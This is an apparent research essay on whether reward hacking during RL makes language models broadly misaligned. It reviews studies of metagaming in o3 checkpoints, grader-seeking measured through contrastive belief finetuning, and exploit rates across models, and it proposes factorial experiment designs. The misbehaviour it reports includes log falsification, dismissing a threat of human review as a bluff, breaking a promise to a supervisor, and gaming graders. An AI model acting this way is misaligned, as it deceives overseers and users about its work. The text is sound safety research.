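Emergent misalignment stayed at or below 0.5% after every kind of training. Each model gave 200 answers, so 0.5% is a single answer, which is still compatible with a true rate of 2%. The AISI team's GPT-OSS-20b had scored only 1.3% on the same type of questions after narrow hacking, with a different judge. Its misalignment had appeared in Monitor Disruption, which Khursheed and colleagues didn't run. Their result shows no sign of a general motive, but it can't show that varied training protected the model.

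Without the ordinary bug-fixing control, a rise in lying could also have been mistaken for a side effect of reward hacking. In the model with assigned rules, the rate of lying under pressure rose from 18.6% to 29.4% after RL in hackable environments, but it also rose to 25.2% after ordinary bug fixing. In the model with value-grounded rules, the rate was higher after ordinary bug fixing (22.7%) than after RL in hackable environments (20.0%).

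Another part of the experiment supports the toolkit hypothesis more directly. In some runs, Khursheed and colleagues mixed in conversations that rewarded the model for following its constitution, including the rule against gaming. As a control, they mixed in ordinary chat instead. The constitution conversations led to less hacking on School of Reward Hacks (26% and 24% in the two models, against 37% in both with ordinary chat), but no less on ImpossibleBench. A model with one general attitude to gaming should have hacked less on both, so these models apparently learned separate habits for conversation and for code.

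The character training is also relevant to another hypothesis from Golechha and colleagues, who suspected that open models resist emergent misalignment because they have a weak sense of self. If so, giving a model a firmer character before RL should make it more vulnerable. The trained characters didn't lead to egregious misalignment, but training on a constitution that covers cheese preferences and loyalty to America is very different from the character training a company gives its main product.

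The toolkit hypothesis describes how hacking spreads in these models better than the general-motive hypothesis does. Its stronger claim, that varied hacks produce less misalignment than narrow ones, has almost no direct support. It also doesn't easily explain Anthropic's result, since Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that their own environments are more varied than Anthropic's. Publication bias may also distort the evidence. Another commenter on their post reported several unpublished, failed attempts to cause emergent misalignment by teaching reward hacking with RL, and OpenAI has reported a similar null result.

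### The runs that would decide

Golechha and colleagues' GPT-OSS-20b scored 18% on Monitor Disruption after prompted hacking in CodeContests, and 14% in a run with both documents and prompt. Without any new training, researchers could run Monitor Disruption with the same judge on the GPT-OSS-20b models that Khursheed and colleagues trained in varied environments. A score near 16% would be evidence against the idea that varied hacks don't change a model's character. A score near zero would support that idea, although the missing hints could also explain it.

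Settling the question takes a model that becomes somewhat misaligned after narrow hacking, so that its score has room to move in either direction. Olmo 32B is a good choice. The smallest complete experiment trains it in four ways:

| | Loopholes open | Loopholes closed |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests with three hacks | One suitable run exists | Needs a new run without a KL penalty |
| Varied environments | New | New |

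All the runs should start from the same checkpoint, without synthetic documents or a KL penalty. The prompt should describe each environment's loopholes in the same style, and its wording should stay the same when the loopholes are closed. The runs with open loopholes should have the same number of hackable updates. The existing prompted baseline doesn't qualify because it used a KL penalty of 0.02, while the Olmo 32B run that scored 6.4% used none. Each cell needs several seeds because two seeds of Olmo 7B differed by 26 points on Frame Colleague. With four seeds per cell, the experiment takes 16 runs, at most one of which already exists. Yudelson and Ivanov keep the code for their environments private but offer it on request.

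Suppose open loopholes raise the overall misalignment score by 4 points in CodeContests. A 10-point rise in the varied environments would then be the first real support for the general-motive hypothesis. A 1-point rise there, with the model hacking just as often, would be the first real support for the toolkit hypothesis. A rise of about 4 points there would mean that variety makes little difference for this model and strengthen the case that the two reproductions disagreed because they trained different models.

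The same 16 models should also attempt tasks outside programming that contain new loopholes and an obvious score. If varied training produces a general drive for reward, the models that received it should hack these tasks often, even when they have to search for the exploit. If misalignment rises by 10 points but hacking on these tasks stays as inconsistent as it was in GPT-OSS-120b, varied training has made the models worse through something other than such a drive.

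## What production training runs can show

A university could probably afford the 16 runs just described, but only a few companies can repeat the training of a frontier model. Outsiders learn about such a run from the models it produces and from what the company chose to measure during training. With either source, researchers can hold some causes fixed, though fewer than in an experiment designed for the purpose.

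### Several checkpoints from one run

Companies save copies of a model throughout training. Giving every copy the same safety tests keeps the parameter count, the architecture and the pretraining constant, so none of these can explain a change between two checkpoints. Everything that happened between the checkpoints still can. If U is the number of updates so far and D_E is the number of different environments the model has met so far, then

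y = constant + β_U · log U + β_E · log D_E

In a hypothetical run, the share of misaligned answers rises from 3% after 500 updates to 9% after 1,500, while the company expands its collection from 100 environments to 300. Because updates and environments both tripled, we can estimate only the sum of their effects, β_U + β_E = 6 / log₁₀ 3, or about 12.6. The amount of training and the environments met along the way rise together within one run, just as size and environment diversity did across different models.

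The company could separate the effect of further training from that of the new environments by copying the checkpoint at update 500 and training the copy for another 1,000 updates on the original 100 environments. If the copy also reaches 9%, the new environments weren't needed to get there. But this takes about as much compute as the training it repeats, and nobody outside the company can do it.

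Successive checkpoints from one run also share its random seed, so collecting more test answers from each checkpoint can't show how a run with a different seed would turn out.

### Metagaming in the training of o3

The best-documented case is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused part of o3's RL, before any safety training. It looked for metagaming, or reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. For example, a model fixing a bug is metagaming if it considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits. This counts even if the model doesn't conclude that it is in a test, or if its guess about the grader is wrong.

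A monitor read the models' written reasoning and flagged metagaming. The share of flagged samples rose during the run on alignment tests, on OpenAI's internal tests of hard engineering tasks, and in games. A narrower measure counted only explicit remarks that the situation looked like an alignment test. The share of samples with such remarks stayed at zero on the engineering tasks but rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although the run included no alignment environments.

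Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In Log Falsification, a test where the model is under pressure to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length hardly changed. Greater ability to spot tests doesn't seem to explain it either, because later checkpoints were not significantly better at judging afterwards whether a transcript came from a test or real use. This evidence is useful because capability normally rises with the amount of RL.

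The increase also depended on incentives. In a question-answering test, the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated and that a high score would block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over the run. It did not increase in a second version, where a low score would block deployment, so the model had not simply learned to mention evaluations more often.

None of these checks can show whether the increase came from more RL or from different environments. That would require knowing which environments the run used and when each was added, which OpenAI has not published. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw the same increase in more recent runs, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one run, but they give no numbers for those runs.

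The run did not produce the broad misalignment that Anthropic reported. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no case of the model taking on a villainous persona, and no misaligned behaviour on two of the question sets from Anthropic's study. They also observed very little successful reward hacking in the training environments, so metagaming can grow without much reward for hacking. But a run with so few successful hacks can't show whether hacking at production scale causes broad misalignment.

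The model still misbehaved without a villainous persona. In many of the alignment tests, misaligned actions stayed about as common as at the start or became more common. The late checkpoint falsified the logs in 95.2% of samples, but that test's prompt pushes the model hard towards a goal, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

### A toy test, and the effect of later training

In a much simpler environment with most of the story removed, the user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones. Other versions swap the two. The late checkpoint gave the answer the grader rewarded more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did. It sometimes did so even when the prompt stated that this would be misaligned, or that humans would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.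 It could also follow a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being extremely hard to reason in.

Writing down an even number takes almost no skill, so the plain version of this test has practically no capability threshold, but the Brainfuck version has one, as does the cipher test in Anthropic's suite.

The released o3 had been through safety training, and its results on the earlier tests changed in different directions:

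| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The Log Falsification result looks like a success for safety training, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or to leave its thoughts about oversight out of its reasoning. The comparison also covers everything that happened between the late checkpoint and release, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one part of the later training.

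### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

The metagaming measure covers only what a model writes, so it can miss a model that acts on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Behaviour is also hard to interpret, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one do the same thing when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research developed a way round this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, make two copies of a model and use synthetic document finetuning to give them opposite beliefs. One copy learns that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other learns the reverse. If R is how often a copy writes comprehensions, the grader gap is

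R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and about zero for one that ignores both.

The documents include a second party because, in early trials that described only one party's taste, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. So a model that wrote comprehensions after learning that the grader liked them might have been trying to please the user.

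Højmark and colleagues usually report the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate R with log(R / (1 − R)). A model that already writes comprehensions 95% of the time can't increase its rate by more than 5 points, however strongly the grader influences it. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 95% to 99% is 1.65, while a rise from 50% to 54% is 0.16.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, fine-tuning 36 models per checkpoint to cover three coding habits and every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law). Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over the other parties grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably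 shrank.

The most striking result came from a version about honesty, in which the model could finish a coding task only by promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Promise broken | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
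|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference in log-odds grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so it may already have been acting as though finishing the task was what mattered.

The same method also provides evidence on the dispute about a general motive. Højmark and colleagues tested two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained from GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, the same two models that Yudelson and Ivanov used. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in the GPT-OSS-120b version and from 2 to 15 in the Kimi K2.5 version. The documents never mentioned the exploits that these models had learned, so the increases are hard to explain if the models learned only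 a set of tricks from hacking. They look more like the result of a general interest in the grader, at least in code, where the models had also learned to hack.

### Comparing models of different sizes

A raw hack rate depends on whether a model finds the hack, can carry it out and needs it. The grader gap on coding style mostly avoids these problems, because practically any model that can program can write both a loop and a comprehension, and neither choice makes the task easier to pass. The method also compares each model with a copy of itself, so a large model's usual style doesn't affect its gap. The difficulty of the hack would therefore not explain a difference in gap between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model.

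Differences in ability can still affect the gap, because a model has to recall the documents during an unrelated task. The gap is roughly r × s, where r is how often the model recalls the documents and s is how far its behavior then shifts toward what the grader rewards. A small model with r = 0.2 and s = 80 points has a gap of 16 points. A large model with r = 0.9 and s = 30 points has a gap of 27 points and appears more reward-seeking, although its behavior shifts much less when it does recall the documents.

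This also affects the o3 result. All four checkpoints answered direct questions about the grader's preferences almost perfectly. In the ten added alignment-flavoured coding tasks, however, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents in 11% of the samples with the longest reasoning, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. The pairings without the grader are a weaker control than they seem, because if a model is indifferent between users and leadership, remembering their tastes more often would leave the gap between those two near zero. A constant preference for the grader, by contrast, would produce a larger measured gap as the model remembered the grader's tastes more often.

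Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only samples whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly. The gap still grew in all three pairings with the grader. But the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on the ten added tasks, so the comparison rests on a small and unusual selection. It may also be better not to remove the effect at all, because a model that thinks of its grader more often is arguably more reward-seeking.

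A gap near zero is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the model does little reward-seeking or that the recipe doesn't suit it. Kimi K2.5 is an example, because all the documents were about OpenAI, whose leadership has no special authority over a model from Moonshot. Its rise from 2 to 15 points is meaningful, but the fact that it stayed below GPT-OSS-120b is much less so. A size sweep, which Højmark and colleagues haven't run, should stay within one model family and report recall during the tasks next to each gap.

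Stating the preferences in the prompt would take far less compute, but it failed to rank the o3 checkpoints. When the statement was in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had the larger grader gaps. With the later GPT-5.5, adding one line that hinted at a hidden test turned the gap from positive to slightly negative. Models sometimes recognize a stated conflict as a test and answer accordingly. Among about 80,000 samples from models that had learned the preferences from documents, the researchers found only one in which the model openly doubted the information, though more capable models may notice more often.

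The results also come from only one o3 training run. The reported probability that the average grader gap grew is practically 100%, but this accounts for uncertainty from sampling answers, not for how much a second training run might differ.

### Awareness of graders in newer models

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from models released in 2026. In Claude Opus 4.8, a detector that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's internal representations differed between environments that were easier and harder to hack, and the difference grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it earn reward. In June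 2026, the evaluation group METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

These findings make it unlikely that o3 was an isolated case. They can't show whether newer models are more aware of graders because of their size, their environments or the amount of RL, since the models differ in all three and each developer measured something different.

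### Two models from one base

Released models can sometimes serve as a natural experiment. The exploit rates mentioned earlier for DeepSeek-V3 (0.6%) and R1-Zero (13.9%) come from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Both models have 671 billion parameters and share an architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek gave V3 mainly supervised fine-tuning and trained R1-Zero with RL directly from the base model. Kunvar Thaman, who built the benchmark, gave both models the same multi-step tasks, tools and instructions. An exploit could be copying answers from a metadata file or inventing the output of a skipped step.

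| Task family | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipelines | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Searching logs | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Speeding up programs | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Reconstructing files | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Overall (95% interval) | 0.6% (0.1–2.6%) | 13.9% (10.0–18.5%) |

The overall intervals are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The rates for individual families are less trustworthy. At the paper's sample sizes, a single exploit in a family would give a rate of about 1% or more, so V3's rates of 0.4–0.8% can't simply be the number of exploits divided by the number of trials.

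Comparing R1-Zero with V3 doesn't show which part of post-training matters. R1-Zero had much more RL, but it also had different training tasks and rewards, and it lacked V3's supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero might exploit loopholes more than V3 because RL taught it to, or because fine-tuning taught V3 not to. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

A third model from the same base, given V3's fine-tuning and then R1-Zero's RL, would help to separate the effects of the two. An exploit rate near 14% would suggest that the RL is responsible, while a rate near 1% would suggest that fine-tuning protects a model even through a long RL run. Neither result would show which environments were responsible, because the model would still be trained on all of R1-Zero's RL environments together.

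Thaman also points to the same pattern at other companies, such as the rise from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. Those pairs are weaker evidence because outsiders can't check whether the models are the same size or had the same pretraining.

### What companies could release

Outsiders can follow a training run if its developers publish intermediate checkpoints, as Olmo 3's do. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model on 76 tasks, measuring how often its answers contained reasoning in favour of things like evading shutdown or deceiving people. The rate was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 38.2% after training on preferred and rejected answers, 46.1% at RL step 200 and 11.8% at the end. RL therefore appears to have made the model safer than it was after supervised fine-tuning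 if judged by the final checkpoint, but less safe if judged by the checkpoint at step 200.

The late fall is better supported than the early rise. Between the fine-tuned model and the final one, such reasoning disappeared on 13 tasks and appeared on 3. If the changes were random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rise during RL was only 6 tasks, and two AI judges agreed on just 55% of the answers at step 200. The researchers cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens. If later checkpoints reason for longer, the judges may have seen less of their conclusions, which could account for some of the fall.

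Checkpoints are much more informative when accompanied by a list of the training environments. The list should give each environment's share of the rollouts, the training steps at which it was added and removed, its source of reward, and any loopholes the developer found. An outsider could then check whether a jump in metagaming began before or after a new group of environments was added.

Olmo 3 also shows how much the training mix can matter at a fixed size. Its developers trained several 7-billion-parameter models with RL directly from the same base model and released them. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these models' final answers gave real help with harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The base model did so 39.0% of the time.

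| RL training mix | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| General | 55.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Mixed | 20.2% |
| Following instructions | 10.3% |

Model size can't explain the 45-point range here. But as Latif and colleagues caution, the models differ in training data and objectives, so the range doesn't show how environments affect safety when the kind of reward is held constant. The mixed model is safer than the average of the other four (31.7%). Variety could be the reason, or the mix could contain a lot of instruction following.

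To go further, outsiders need runs in which the developer removed a single component. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) gives a small example with Qwen3-4B, comparing RL on a mixture of general and safety prompts with RL on 5,000 general prompts and no safety reward. Leaving out the safety part lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points in the ordinary model, but by only 1.4 points in a model that had received extra safety training before RL. The effect of removing a component can thus depend heavily on earlier training, so a company can't safely assume that ablations on a small research model hold for its main one.

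Repeating a whole production run without one component would be very expensive, but a company could train a second copy from a checkpoint saved just before the component was added. If a group of environments is added for the last 10% of a run, training a copy without it takes about another 10% of the RL compute. The copy should receive the same number of updates, with other environments of the same kinds replacing the omitted group. The company wouldn't have to publish the weights of either copy. Outside testers could compare them under an arrangement similar to the one in which Apollo's researchers studied o3's unreleased checkpoints with OpenAI.

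## Crossing model size with environment mix in one experiment

If a company trains two copies of a production model, one with a group of environments and one without, it learns what those environments do to a model of that size. A smaller model might react differently. To find out, an experimenter has to train a model for every combination of size and environment mix. Statisticians call this a factorial design, with size and environment mix as its factors and each combination as a cell.

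Suppose such an experiment gives these invented rates of misaligned answers:

| | 8 environments | 64 environments |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2% | 2% |
| 32 billion parameters | 10% | 40% |

As in the earlier invented example, two one-factor experiments that start from the top left cell would miss most of the effect. They would show no rise from variety and a rise of 8 percentage points from size, which together predict 10% for the large model in 64 environments. The other 30 points appear only when both factors change.

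### Main effects and interaction

The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the levels of the other factor. More environments add 0 points in the small model and 30 in the large one, so the main effect of environment variety is 15 points, which is not the effect in either model. The interaction is the difference between the effects in the two models, here 30 points.

The next table gives these effects in log-odds as well:

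| | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of variety in the small model | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of variety in the large model | 30 | 1.79 |
| Effect of size with 8 environments | 8 | 1.69 |
| Effect of size with 64 environments | 38 | 3.49 |
| Main effect of variety | 15 | 0.90 |
| Main effect of size | 23 | 2.59 |
| Interaction | 30 | 1.79 |

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. If the small model had gone from 2% to 11%, variety would have added 9 points there and 30 in the large model, an interaction of 21 points. But variety would have multiplied the odds by about 6 in both models, so the interaction in log-odds would be almost zero. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines interaction separately for differences, risk ratios and odds ratios, and *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*,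 a psychology paper, notes that changing the scale can remove some interactions. Changing the scale can't remove the interaction in the invented table, because two equal rates stay equal on every scale. Percentage points are closer to what users would experience, while log-odds work better for rates near zero. An experimenter should choose the scale for the main test before seeing the data and report results on both scales.

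For more than two sizes or environment sets, the experimenter can fit a model:

logit(p) = a + b · log N + c · log D + d · (log N)(log D) + u

Here logit(p) is the log-odds of the misbehaviour rate p, N is the parameter count, D is the number of environments, d measures the interaction, and u is a random effect that shifts all of one run's answers and differs from run to run. With logarithms to base 2, the invented table covers 2.2 doublings of model size and 3 doublings of the number of environments, so d = 1.79 / (2.2 × 3), or about 0.27. Each doubling of size adds 0.27 to the effect of doubling the number of environments. Subtracting the average from log N and log D before fitting helps, because otherwise b is the effect of size at D = 1, which no run used.

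### Small models at the floor

Varied environments may have changed the small model's motives even though both of its measured rates are 2%. As with the cipher test, the score depends on e, the chance that a model is able to misbehave, and m, the chance that it misbehaves when able. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of all answers, the measured rate is roughly 2% + e × m.

Suppose that moving from 8 to 64 environments raises m from 8% to 38% in both models. The large model is always able (e = 1), so it scores 10% and then 40%. The small model is able only 1% of the time, so it scores 2.08% and then 2.38%, both of which round to 2%. This reproduces the invented table exactly, including its 30-point interaction, even though variety changed both models' motives equally. Using log-odds doesn't help, because false positives also mask the small model's change on that scale. This is a floor effect,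 in which the measure can't go low enough, or rise far enough above its background, to register a difference.

An apparent size threshold can also depend on how strongly the training induces misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned with both seeds. But all 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned. Larger models were more affected in both cases. This suggests that the smaller models could score badly on the benchmark, but that insecure code did not reliably make them do so. Part of the difference may also arise because medical advice is closer to the benchmark's questions about harm.

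To detect a floor, the experimenter can fine-tune the smallest model directly on bad behaviour as a positive control and check that its test score rises. If it doesn't, the experimenter should not use that test to compare sizes. Before training anything, experimenters could also simulate their own design with the rates they expect, to see how often a floor alone would produce an interaction. *Robustness of statistical methods* simulated two-by-two experiments with increasingly severe floors, including some with two main effects and no interaction, and counted how often each kind of analysis detected each effect.

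### Counting runs instead of prompts

For a question about training, the sample size is the number of training runs, because more answers from one model can't show how a run with another seed would have turned out.

In Golechha and colleagues' document setting, two seeds of Olmo 7B scored 65% and 39% on Frame Colleague. The standard deviation of these scores is their difference divided by √2, or about 18.4 points. If each score comes from 100 answers, sampling noise contributes about 5 points. Collecting 10,000 answers per seed would lower the standard deviation only to about 17.7 points, because the variances add.

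The number of runs per arm needed to detect a difference Δ is approximately

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to a power of 80% (the probability of detecting a difference that is really there). With σ = 18 and Δ = 20, n is 12.7. A small correction for having to estimate σ brings it to about 14 runs per arm, or 28 in total.

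However, two seeds give an extremely crude estimate of σ. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points to almost 600, even though the standard deviation of a percentage can't exceed 50. The experiment needs about 4 runs per arm if σ is 8 points and about 37 if it is 30. Golechha and colleagues also report 44% and 71% for two seeds of Olmo 7B with both documents and prompt, and 25% and 15% for two seeds of Olmo 32B with documents alone. Pooling the three pairs gives an estimate of 16 points, which would require about 11 runs per arm, but the interval still runs from 9 to 59. A pilot with five or six runs of one cell would be a much better basis for planning.

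Ordinary performance seems to vary far less between runs. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), the average score on six mathematics benchmarks after GRPO had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points over three seeds. Three GRPO runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5%. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found somewhat more variation, 0.012 to 0.076, in a score for agreement with Democratic positions. One likely reason mathematics scores vary less is that the reward pushes every run towards the same correct answers, whereas a coding reward doesn't determine how the model treats a colleague in an unrelated story. Researchers used to mathematics benchmarks could easily plan far too few safety runs.

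Averaging over many tests lowers the variation between runs. Each run's score in *Shallow Beliefs* averages ten measures, and the range of these scores suggests a standard deviation of about 5 points for the original model and 9 for the one trained on documents. The required number of runs depends on σ², so lowering the variation can save many runs. In *What Broke & Why*, a book on small-scale RL, Verma (2026) describes a setup with a third of the usual variation between seeds, which cut the required number from 56 to about 7. Verma also warns against using the wrong standard deviation in the formula, such as the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of the test.

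### What has to change between repeats

The problem of variation between random seeds is older than language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

Changing only the seed between repeats may not be enough to show how much results vary. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to correct its mistakes on websites, and crossed several draws of the training data with several seeds. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. The data draw and other differences between runs accounted for the rest, and on the hardest correction the draw alone accounted for 48%. In an experiment on environment variety, the draw is the choice of environments,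 so repeats should vary that choice as well as the seed.

Sahu and Pandey also show how an average can mislead. Five runs on one correction succeeded in 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76% of test cases, so the mean of 53% is not close to any run's score. Reward hacking may behave similarly, since it either takes hold in a run or doesn't. The model above assumes a bell-shaped random effect, and Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that error estimates become inaccurate when data violate a test's assumptions. Publishing every run's score is a simple safeguard against misleading averages.

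Detecting an interaction takes even more runs, because an interaction combines four cell averages, each with its own noise. With σ = 18, detecting an interaction of 20 points takes about 26 runs per cell, or 104 in total, compared with 28 in total for a simple difference of the same size. Accepting more false positives helps little. *Power for tests of interaction*, an epidemiological study, found that doing so usefully increased power in only 11 of 27 scenarios, even by a lenient standard.

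### A design with 128 runs

An experiment could feasibly use the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found frequent hacking in this family at 7 and 14 billion parameters but very little at 1.5 billion, so leaving out the smallest model reduces the risk that hacking will be too rare to compare across conditions.

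Each model trains on 8 or 64 environments, half of them hackable. The 8 are always part of the 64, and every run has 1,000 updates, 500 of them on hackable environments. The number of different hacks grows with the number of environments, as it probably would in a production mix. An effect could therefore come from the hacks or from the surrounding tasks, but it makes sense to find out whether there is an effect before trying to separate these two causes.

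To vary which environments are drawn, the experimenter puts a pool of 128 environments into eight random orders, alternating hackable and clean ones. The first 8 environments in each order form a small set, and the first 64 form a large one. Every cell gets eight runs, one per order, each with a new seed. Because every order appears in every cell, an unusually bad draw affects both small and large models.

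Each environment needs an exact measure of true reward, like the one Khalifa and colleagues built for their number puzzles, so that the experimenter can count hacks. The hacks in the two sets should also be equally hard to find. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hacking fell steadily as the researchers hid the solution file more thoroughly, so a large set with better-hidden files could look safer for that reason alone.

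Half of the main cells use patched checkers, and patching will probably take longer than expected. *Avalon-M1* reports that 305 fixes were merged across 114 environment repositories during the training run, even though the environments had been audited beforehand. One environment's feedback included the names of hidden tests. The experimenter should therefore run a pilot with the 32-billion-parameter model, which is likely to find the most loopholes, and fix the problems it reveals. The environments should then stay frozen, because further repairs would make later runs train in different environments from earlier ones.

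Finally, in four extra cells the prompt describes the hacks.

| | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable checkers | 2 cells | 2 cells | 2 cells |
| Patched checkers | 2 cells | 2 cells | 2 cells |
| Hackable checkers, hacks described | 2 cells | None | 2 cells |
| Runs, at 8 per cell | 48 | 32 | 48 |

The total is 128 runs. Each of the eight orders gives one estimate of the interaction, which is the effect of variety in the largest model minus its effect in the smallest, both with hackable checkers. The main analysis tests whether the average of these eight estimates differs from zero. If runs vary by 7 points, as they roughly did in *Shallow Beliefs*, the test has 80% power to detect an interaction of about 14 points, or slightly larger because there are only eight estimates. If runs vary by 18 points, as on Frame Colleague, the interaction must be about 36 points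 to be detected with the same power. The main outcome should therefore be an average over many evaluations.

The same runs are much less able to show whether patching changes the interaction. That comparison involves eight cells, and with a variation of 7 points it could detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

### Half the runs

The textbook way to save runs is a fractional factorial design, which trains a balanced part of the full table. With two sizes, two environment sets, two kinds of checker, and hacks described or not, the full table has 16 cells and the standard half has 8. The drawback is aliasing, which makes two effects impossible to tell apart. Here the standard half would include the large model with 64 hackable environments only with the hacks described, and the large model with 8 hackable environments only without a description. The standard half is a bad choice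 because describing a hack very probably leads to more hacking, and this would look like an interaction between model size and environment variety.

A hand-picked half is safer:

- the smallest and largest models on both sets with hackable checkers (4 cells)
- patched checkers for the smallest model on 8 environments and the largest on 64 (2 cells)
- the smallest model on both hackable sets with the hacks described (2 cells)

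This takes 64 runs and, if compute is proportional to parameter count, about 45% of the compute. It measures the main interaction just as precisely, because all four cells needed to estimate it keep their eight runs.

The reduced experiment omits the 14-billion-parameter model, so it can't distinguish a sudden jump between 7 and 32 billion parameters from a steady rise. It also loses most of the evidence on ordinary RL. If both patched cells show little misalignment, hacking is a credible cause of the misalignment in the other cells. If the large model in 64 patched environments is also misaligned, the experiment can't tell whether size, variety or their combination caused the misalignment without hacking. It also can't show how the large model responds to a description of the hacks.

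### What each hypothesis predicts

Writing down the predictions before training makes it harder to explain away a surprising result. The rates here are invented, and only their pattern matters. The four middle columns are for hackable checkers without descriptions.

| Hypothesis | 7B, 8 env. | 7B, 64 env. | 32B, 8 env. | 32B, 64 env. | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone causes misalignment | 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% | Patched runs stay near 5% |
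| Varied hacking creates a general motive | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% | Patched runs stay near 5% |
| Narrow hacking does more damage | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% | Patched runs stay near 5% |
| Misalignment needs a large model and variety | 5% | 5% | 5% | 30% | Describing the hacks barely changes the 7B model |
| Variety is enough, but the 7B model misses the hacks | 5% | 5% | 5% | 30% | With the hacks described, the 7B model reaches 30% on 64 environments |
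| RL causes misalignment without hacking | Any | Any | Any | Any | Patched runs show the same pattern |

The fourth and fifth hypotheses predict the same four rates, so we need the cells with described hacks to tell them apart. Those cells help only if the 7-billion-parameter model has passed the positive control and, with the hacks described, hacks about as often as the largest model. If it still doesn't hack, it may lack the skill, and we can't infer from its low misalignment how hacking would affect it.

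The hack rate also matters for the third hypothesis. Each hackable environment gets 125 updates in the small set but about 16 in the large one. If the models hack less in the large set, lower misalignment there may simply reflect less hacking. Lower misalignment supports the hypothesis only if hacking is equally common in both sets.

A mixture of these patterns is quite likely, for example 5, 10, 15 and 40%. The fitted model handles mixtures better than choosing one row does, because it estimates how much each factor contributes.

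### Equal updates, equal compute and learning rates

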